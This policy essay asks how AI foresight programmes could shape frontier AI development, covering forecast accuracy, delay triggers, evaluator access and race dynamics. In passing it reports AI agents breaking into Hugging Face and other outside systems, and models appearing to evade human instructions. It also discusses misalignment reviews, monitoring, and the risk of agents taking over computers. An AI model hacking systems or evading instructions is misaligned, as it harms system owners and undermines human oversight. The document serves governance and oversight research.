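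Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that officials across government have used the first set to stress-test policies. She gives no example of a policy that changed. A department could reasonably test a policy and keep it, but the exercise would then have done no more than make officials more confident in an existing decision.

### Work without a client

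Neither of the private efforts has a particular client. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 onwards, with one ending in which companies race and another in which they slow down. Its five writers drew on trends, war games, comments from experts and one writer's experience of working at OpenAI. They aimed to predict accurately and stated that the scenario was not a recommendation. They chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely year for the key developments, although their median dates were somewhat later.

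The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has since also begun to make recommendations. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The other private effort is LEAP, a monthly survey series introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to track what different groups expect from AI. Participants include computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. LEAP repeated one of its first questions after nine months, whereas the Japanese technology surveys repeated theirs about every five years.

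The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth round, held in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

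| Effort | Who set it up | Method | Participants | Intended client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Annual review of evidence, with shorter updates | More than 100 experts | Policymakers in many countries |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | Annual scientific assessment | 40 members | UN member states |
| OECD work on AI futures | OECD | Survey, interviews and four scenarios | Expert group, survey respondents and interviewees | Governments |
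| British AI scenarios | Government Office for Science | Workshops, voting and five scenarios | More than 70 experts for the 2023 set | British government departments |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | One detailed scenario with two endings | Five authors, with comments from experts | Nobody in particular |
| LEAP | Forecasting Research Institute | Monthly forecasting surveys | At least 264 experts and superforecasters, plus the public | Nobody in particular |

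### Readers, citations and one possible effect on a law

People in government notice this work. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Even if the scenario worried him, it did not lead him to favour regulating AI. Sixteen months later, at the signing of the White House accord, he praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulation.

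Official citations are often little more than announcements. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the report's findings and lists the Australians who took part. Many other citations come from people doing similar work. Bengio and colleagues used OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Government Office for Science cited Bengio and colleagues. This is a sensible way to share evidence, but none of these bodies decides whether a company trains a model.

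The closest AI foresight has come to a traceable effect on a law is in California. In June 2025, a working group convened by the governor cited the first International AI Safety Report in its own report on frontier AI policy. Legislators then referred to the working group's recommendations in the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the state's law on safety frameworks.

The international report probably made little difference to whether California had such a law. The legislature had passed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024, before the first full report appeared, and the governor had vetoed it. Two of the working group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also belong to the writing group for the 2026 international report. Like the Swedish professors who advised both foresight panels and ministries, they might have given California the same advice without it. The international report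 may still have made a second bill easier to defend, because the bill's supporters could cite evidence that many governments had helped to assemble.

### What persuaded the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he came to favour slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build better AI. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and he thought a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe.

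Forecasting played a part, because Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet. But he had extrapolated this himself from an incident that had already happened. Working models persuaded him after early warnings had failed to. He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

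Amodei gave a more general reason for the November training delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". She adds that pressure on the industry had grown in recent months as models appeared to evade human instructions.

Foresight could have influenced decisions less directly. *AI 2027* described AI speeding up AI research more than a year before Amodei cited it as a reason for caution, and someone who had read the scenario might have recognised the danger sooner. There is no good way to test this, because people who run AI companies had been discussing the same possibility for years.

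The best candidate for a company policy influenced by AI foresight is Anthropic's 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Lifland points out that the AI Futures Project had already written about such periods, sometimes calling them "deployment lags". Amodei calls the idea "a promising proposal", which suggests that he did not think of it himself. But he could have heard it from several people, including his own staff, and similar wording is weak evidence of influence here, as it was in Sweden.

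### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Experts have mostly expected AI advances to come later than they did, whereas respondents to the British Delphi survey in the 1990s mostly expected developments too early.

Some of the best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and about related technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be resolved. Participants gave low probabilities to results that AI later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

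| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

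A good forecaster will sometimes give a 10 per cent chance to something that happens. These four results also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. But an AI foresight programme would need to predict that improvement correctly.

The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and these climate technologies, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Austrian researchers who studied Delphi surveys had also found that specialists were more optimistic.

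Individual participants did not beat a simple rule of extending the existing trend. The median of their answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but no better than the rule. The institute notes that the rule had an advantage, because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, an organiser who wants only a date might do as well by extending the trend as by asking a panel of experts.

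### Why the newer forecasts were also too slow

LEAP provides a more recent example. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. When LEAP's eighth survey round opened on 20 April 2026, the record at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

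Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months would require doubling about every seven months. Earlier that April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months. At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would become about 5.5 to 6.5 hours by the end of December. The median expert therefore either expected the recent trend to slow sharply or did not extend it properly.

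In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who takes part in LEAP, says he thinks he made both kinds of mistake. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that an improvement from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. Models had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

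The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof solving one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

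Todd finds that the heads of AI companies made better predictions than most, though they were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Their better record is awkward for anyone who wants independent foresight, because they have an obvious interest in making their products sound impressive. They also see unreleased models, which probably explains much of their advantage.

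Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on many measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July. They had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5 per cent. But OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

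By November the same group thought that AI was speeding up its own development sooner than in the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR's staff would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, this had less than a 4 per cent chance even in the most aggressive version of their model.

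The people who follow AI most closely disagree widely about how soon it will be able to automate white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that it will be able to automate all such work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The median LEAP expert expects something similar around 2050, if it happens this century. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions does not show whom to believe, because in the 2022 tournament it had almost no relationship to how dangerous they thought the distant future would be.

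If a government has to choose, the recent record is a reason to give the earlier dates more weight than the expert median does. A government that trusts the median date for AGI risks having its rules ready too late, whereas a British ministry that trusted the Delphi dates in 1995 risked paying for research too soon.

### Forecasting the effect of a delay

On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, the AI Futures Project published an estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate cannot have influenced the decision, which came first.

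A company could still use this kind of forecast, because it compares actions the company might take. The group also estimated the effect of waiting periods, assuming the company kept them up throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
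| 60- to 90-day waiting period, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day waiting period could matter several times as much as the six-week delay, which got most of the headlines. This is probably because the waiting period applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next, so the lost time adds up. The six-week delay holds up one training run once, and researchers carry on with other work in the meantime.

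The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful because the group's model had just underestimated how fast AI research was accelerating. The estimates for the longer waiting period also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland acknowledges is generous. The ranking is more reliable than the number of days, because an error in the expected pace of progress would probably shift all the estimates in the same direction.

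## What would make an AI foresight programme influence frontier development?

An AI foresight programme would have the best chance of influencing frontier development if it advised a body that can stop a release, reported at least every three months, and agreed in advance which findings would require someone to act. It would also need information that companies now share only on their own terms. None of the six conditions drawn from the older programmes fully holds for frontier AI. Better programme design could meet most of them, but it will be hard to find a client with the power to stop a release.

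Most published proposals use the term "anticipatory governance". *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the capacity to manage a new technology while institutions can still intervene effectively, with foresight as a regular part of policymaking. The main official proposal, the OECD's *Steering AI's future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), applies five elements to AI: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. A government could have all five without making anyone responsible for deciding whether to delay a model.

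Other proposals are narrower. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) suggests monitoring AI in a single industry, where a safety regulator could be an obvious client. Governments already know plenty of foresight methods. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identifies eight kinds in national AI strategies, used most explicitly in Europe. Getting somebody to act on the results is harder, as it was in Britain in the 1990s.

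### Three possible clients

The first condition, that the client makes the decisions, is mostly unmet for frontier AI, because company executives make most of the decisions and none of the large foresight efforts works for them. A programme could try to advise a government with power over releases, a group of companies bound by an agreement, or a public funder of safety research.

A government can keep a model off the market or withdraw it, as the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026. Foresight could help officials decide, months before a company presents a finished model, which abilities would justify a delay. But by the time officials see the model, the company may have been using it in its own research for some time.

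An agreement among companies could also cover training and internal use. The six companies that signed the White House accord are the obvious group to start with. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are rivals, but all four have already let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies, in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An agreement to delay models would be much harder to reach than that one-month assessment of existing risks, and competition law might limit what rivals can promise each other about release dates.

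A public funder of safety research is the nearest match to the clients of the 1990s. It controls its own budget, so it could act on a panel's advice without persuading anyone else. For example, if a panel expected AI agents to become too numerous for people to supervise, the funder could pay for research on automated monitoring. But the funder cannot make a company use the results, and a three-year grant may end after the models it concerns are obsolete. Relabelling would also be a problem, because much ordinary AI research can pass as safety research.

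| Condition | Government with power over release | Companies bound by an agreement | Public funder of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the decision | Release, but rarely training or internal use | Training, internal use and release | Only its own grants |
| Gets results in time | Possible, if it can act within weeks | Possible, since companies can act within days | Possible for grants, often too late for particular models |
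| Has money or authority | Legal powers | Whatever the agreement provides | A research budget |
| Can assign the task | Yes, to a regulator | Yes, to each company | Yes, to research teams |
| Is independent | Of companies more than of ministers | Hardly | Fairly |
| Involves those who must act | Only with a legal duty or goodwill | Yes | Researchers, but not necessarily companies |

A government with power over releases looks like the best main client, because it can act against a company's wishes. An agreement among companies could then extend the same rules to internal use. A programme for a research funder would be easier to set up and would probably achieve something, but its effect on frontier development would be slow and indirect.

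A government can have this power and still not want advice. The Trump administration, for example, prefers voluntary commitments. The European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, may be a more willing client. When Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would keep European regulation up to date, 84 per cent thought it important to give the AI Office and national authorities enough resources for enforcement, a higher share than for any other measure. Some respondents also wanted the office to have a mandate for foresight. But the Commission has little power over internal use in California, so it would control only part of the decision.

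### How often a programme would have to report

The second condition, that results arrive before the decision, is harder to meet than it was in the 1990s. Britain took 24 months to get from its White Paper, published in May 1993, to the first follow-up funding, offered through the Foresight Challenge in May 1995. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 28 points in 24 months.

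OpenAI's o1-mini held the record in September 2024 with 136.6 points. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. The record rose 12 times in those 21 months, or about once every seven and a half weeks. A programme that started work when o1-mini came out and kept to the British timetable would have offered its first funding in September 2026, after at least a dozen better models had appeared.

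A programme can work out how often it must report from how much change its client can tolerate. A new development may have to wait for the next report's cut-off date, after which the programme needs time to write the report and the client needs time to act. Suppose the client wants to respond before the frontier moves more than 7 points, or roughly three new records. At 14 points a year, that allows half a year. If writing takes two months and the response takes one, reports can be at most three months apart.

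Progress may already be faster than 14 points a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including all developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The table therefore also shows what would happen if the whole frontier moved twice as fast as Epoch AI's trend. Apart from the British 24 months, the timetables are illustrative.

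| Timetable | Longest wait for action | Movement at 14 points a year | Movement at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1993–95 | 24 months | 28 points | 56 points |
| Annual report, 4 months to write, 2 to respond | 18 months | 21 points | 42 points |
| Quarterly report, 2 months to write, 1 to respond | 6 months | 7 points | 14 points |
| Monthly report, 2 weeks to write, 2 to respond | 2 months | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |

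If the pace of progress doubled, the client would have only three months, and writing and responding to a quarterly report would use up all of that time. The programme would then have to report monthly or write much faster. Points on the index are only a rough guide to danger. A model that gained 2 points by learning to break into power stations might be more dangerous than one that gained 7 by getting better at mathematics. Epoch AI itself uses four measures to test whether progress has accelerated, and a programme should also follow several, including some that measure specific dangers.

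Reports this frequent could easily be shallow. The British panels had nine months and still chose their priorities before the survey results arrived, and nobody could consult 10,000 people every quarter. But most of a programme's work can be done less often. A large and varied group could spend a year deciding which outcomes matter and which actions would be acceptable, while a small team updates the evidence each month. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly treats foresight as a standing system instead of a one-off exercise, and combines forecasts with qualitative work. AI may also save time. In a survey of 167 practitioners used in the OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, most already used AI in their work, and many reported significant time savings.

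A yearly scenario exercise could arrive in time to inform decisions about data centres. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that governments should steer AI infrastructure early, before investments, technical standards and access rules make it hard to change. But a yearly exercise could not help with a decision like OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. Even a monthly report would often come too late for such decisions, so the client would need to have agreed beforehand what to do.

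### When a forecast changes the decision

A trigger is a finding, fixed in advance, that obliges a named body to take or review a named action. It could supply the third and fourth conditions, which were that somebody has reserved money or authority for follow-up and that the recommendations are specific enough to assign. To choose a sensible trigger, the client first has to know when a delay is worth its cost. In the simplest case, that is when

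probability of harm × share of the harm averted × size of the loss > cost of delay.

Suppose a developer could release a model now or in three months. In this invented example, the model could cause $500 billion in losses. The delay would cost $2 billion but would avert 20 per cent of those losses by giving the developer time to fix some weaknesses. It breaks even if the probability of harm is 2 ÷ (0.20 × 500), or 2 per cent. Now suppose a foresight panel changes the client's estimate of that probability.

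| Estimate before | Estimate after | Expected loss averted by delay, after | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | $1.5 billion | Release | Release |
| 1.5% | 3% | $3 billion | Release | Delay |
| 3% | 10% | $10 billion | Delay | Delay |
| 3% | 1% | $1 billion | Delay | Release |

In the first row, the panel triples the estimated risk, which might attract press coverage, but the client still releases the model. In the second, a smaller proportional change reverses the decision because the estimate crosses 2 per cent. In the third, the largest change does not alter the decision, though it might justify a longer delay. The last row shows that good foresight can also support an earlier release.

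A panel can change the client's decision even if it leaves the probability estimate unchanged. Suppose the estimate stays at 1.5 per cent, but the panel finds that engineers could fix twice as many weaknesses in three months as the client thought. The delay would then avert 40 per cent of the loss, and its expected benefit would rise from $1.5 billion to $3 billion, making delay the better choice. Research on what a delay could achieve may therefore be as useful as another survey about dates.

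The same calculation shows why the choice of client matters so much. A company may be worth far less than the damage its model could do. If its owners can lose at most $20 billion, and all else is equal, the delay is worthwhile for them only if the probability exceeds 2 ÷ (0.20 × 20), or 50 per cent. At a forecast probability of 3 per cent, the delay is worthwhile for a government that counts the whole loss, but not for a company that counts only its own.

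Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, and a client could argue about them indefinitely, so a trigger should depend on something observable. For instance, the rule might apply if two of three evaluators find that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The developer would then have 48 hours to stop using the model in its own research, and the regulator would have 14 days to decide what to do next. The restriction would end after 30 days unless the regulator extended it and published a reason. These details are also invented, but a workable trigger must be equally definite on each point.

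Somebody other than the developer also has to judge whether the finding has occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy. The update may have been justified, since early thresholds are often badly worded, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, can revise the thresholds it applies to itself.

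Experts who fix triggers in advance may choose the wrong warning signs, so a rule could stop a harmless model while a dangerous one passes every test. The trigger could therefore require a quick review instead of an automatic ban, and any change to its wording could apply only to models that have not yet been tested. Ministers might also object to letting evaluators decide policy. They could keep the final decision if they had to make it by a set date and explain it in public.

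The client should reserve money as well. A pause achieves little if the evaluators have no staff and nobody has paid for the research it was meant to allow. Ireland found the money after its foresight exercise, but it had a large development plan to draw on.

### What outsiders can learn from companies

The fifth condition, independence, depends heavily on access to information. Companies control almost everything a panel on frontier AI would need to know, including how their own agents behave.

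METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

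Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A foresight panel that could read only the public version might therefore have been too reassured.

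By the time this review appeared, METR had better access. According to Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that, for the study of research speed, METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

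Even then, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. This is a reasonable compromise for the public, but a government deciding whether to delay a model should not have to rely on a summary. A law could let evaluators give the client a confidential version that includes the redacted evidence.

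Outside access has already brought some problems to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In August, having to assemble transcripts for METR, an outside organisation, led staff to a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which came to light before METR had analysed any of the material. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

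Outside review can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version broadly as METR's revised review anticipated. This shows some influence on how Anthropic describes its risks, but not that METR changed what the company trained or released.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is weak, because a bank cannot send its supervisor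 away.

The objection is stronger against METR as a regulator than as a source of evidence, since its reviews contain findings that embarrass Anthropic. A foresight programme could address much of the problem if a law guaranteed access and the client chose and paid several evaluators. It could also bar people from assessing a company where they recently worked or have close personal ties. In a field this small, such rules would exclude some of the best-informed candidates, so the programme would need to train new evaluators.

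Access also depends on whether employees feel free to answer questions. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and responded that talking to METR was his job.

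Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It issued an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but did not publicly specify what the three had done.

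Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. A company needs to punish careless handling of secrets, but also has an interest in keeping embarrassing facts from evaluators. Either way, an OpenAI employee who read about the case might answer the next evaluator's questions less fully. The researchers feared this. A programme could reduce the effect by agreeing in writing what employees may share, and by requiring an independent person to examine any dispute before the company dismisses someone for talking to an evaluator.

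### Participation without capture

The sixth condition is that the people who would have to act take part. This is the easiest condition to meet, at least formally. Companies already comment on international reports and give some evaluators access. But their participation can make the programme less independent, because the people who know most about frontier models work for the firms that sell them.

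Leaving companies out of a foresight programme can make its findings easier for them to dismiss. For a mid-2024 study of European AI policy, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, EU institutions and industry. Only 29 took part over two rounds, with two industry respondents in the first and one in the second. In the second round, 80 per cent of respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. They may well be right, but a company could easily object that so few of them came from industry.

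Capture is a danger even with companies that support regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thought some of its provisions were good, but the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that the company had helped pass California's frontier AI law and had argued for a stronger version. If a company can support regulation in general and still try to limit a regulator's power over its own products, it should not have a vote on when a trigger applies.

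A programme could instead have company staff give evidence, correct factual mistakes and explain what each action would cost, while people without a financial interest decide what the evidence means. Companies might cooperate less if they have no vote, and the British organisers found that people feel more committed to results they helped produce. The companies could therefore help negotiate what each trigger requires before anyone knows which of them will reach it first. Each would then have some reason to avoid rules that are too weak for its rivals or too harsh for itself.

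### Rivals, races and false consensus

Competition can stop a programme from influencing development even if everyone accepts its forecasts. In the earlier example, a delay costing $2 billion averted 20 per cent of a possible $500 billion loss, so it was worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeded 2 per cent. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay might avert only 5 per cent of the loss, which raises the break-even probability to 2 ÷ (0.05 × 500), or 8 per cent. At a forecast probability of 3 per cent, a company acting alone should therefore release its model. But if all the leading companies delay together, they again avert 20 per cent of the loss, so they should all wait.

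Companies can make this problem worse by treating a lead as necessary for safety. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic puts pressure on other companies to build AI responsibly by showing that it can be done. He argues that this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier. After the White House accord, Anthropic also commented that "you can't do safety from second place", which Mowshowitz lists among criticisms of the company. Amodei did not defend how Anthropic had handled that remark, but a company with this strategy is unlikely to follow advice that would leave it well behind.

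Conditional triggers could help. Each company would promise to delay only once its main competitors had made the same promise, and evaluators with access to all the companies would check. This would not bind Chinese developers unless they or their government joined, so the objection remains strong for long delays, but it is weaker for actions that take little time, such as protecting model weights from theft or improving the monitoring of agents. Companies could take these steps first, which would also give them some protection against rivals.

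Publishing forecasts could speed up an AI race. If a respected panel announced that AI would soon be able to automate most AI research, investors might offer more money and governments might urge their own companies to hurry. The companies already know much of what such a panel could tell them, so a general date would probably affect politicians and investors more than engineers. Technical details are different, and Anthropic's reason for its redactions deserves to be taken seriously. A programme could publish the dangers it expects and the actions it recommends, while giving detailed evidence about new research methods only to the client. If it also kept the dates secret, it would be asking the public to accept restrictions without explaining why.

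A programme might also make experts seem to agree more than they do. Answers in a Delphi survey can converge because participants conform, and a client in a hurry will want a single number. Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi, a variant meant to map disagreements and the assumptions behind them. They asked people how likely and how desirable various policies were, let new experts join in the second round, and did not ask anyone to revise earlier answers.

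Among respondents, 86 per cent called robust global AI governance by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. An ordinary forecast would have reported only the second figure. A minister who saw that figure alone might give up on the idea, although low expectations of governments may help make it unlikely.

Even a Policy Delphi can produce a misleading consensus. Ojanen and colleagues report a "high" consensus of 82 per cent that severe safety restrictions on larger models were "neutral to unlikely" in the next few years, but half of that 82 per cent had answered neutral rather than unlikely. Publishing the full range of answers, as the study does, lets readers notice this.

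For a decision about delay, the programme should also show which experts put the probability of harm above the break-even point and which put it below. Suppose half of them put it at 0.5 per cent and half at 10 per cent. The average is 5.25 per cent, well above the 2 per cent break-even point in the example, but no expert holds that view and half of them would release the model. The panel could then ask both sides which test result would change their minds. If they agree on one, the client can run that test before it decides, and make the result a trigger for later models.
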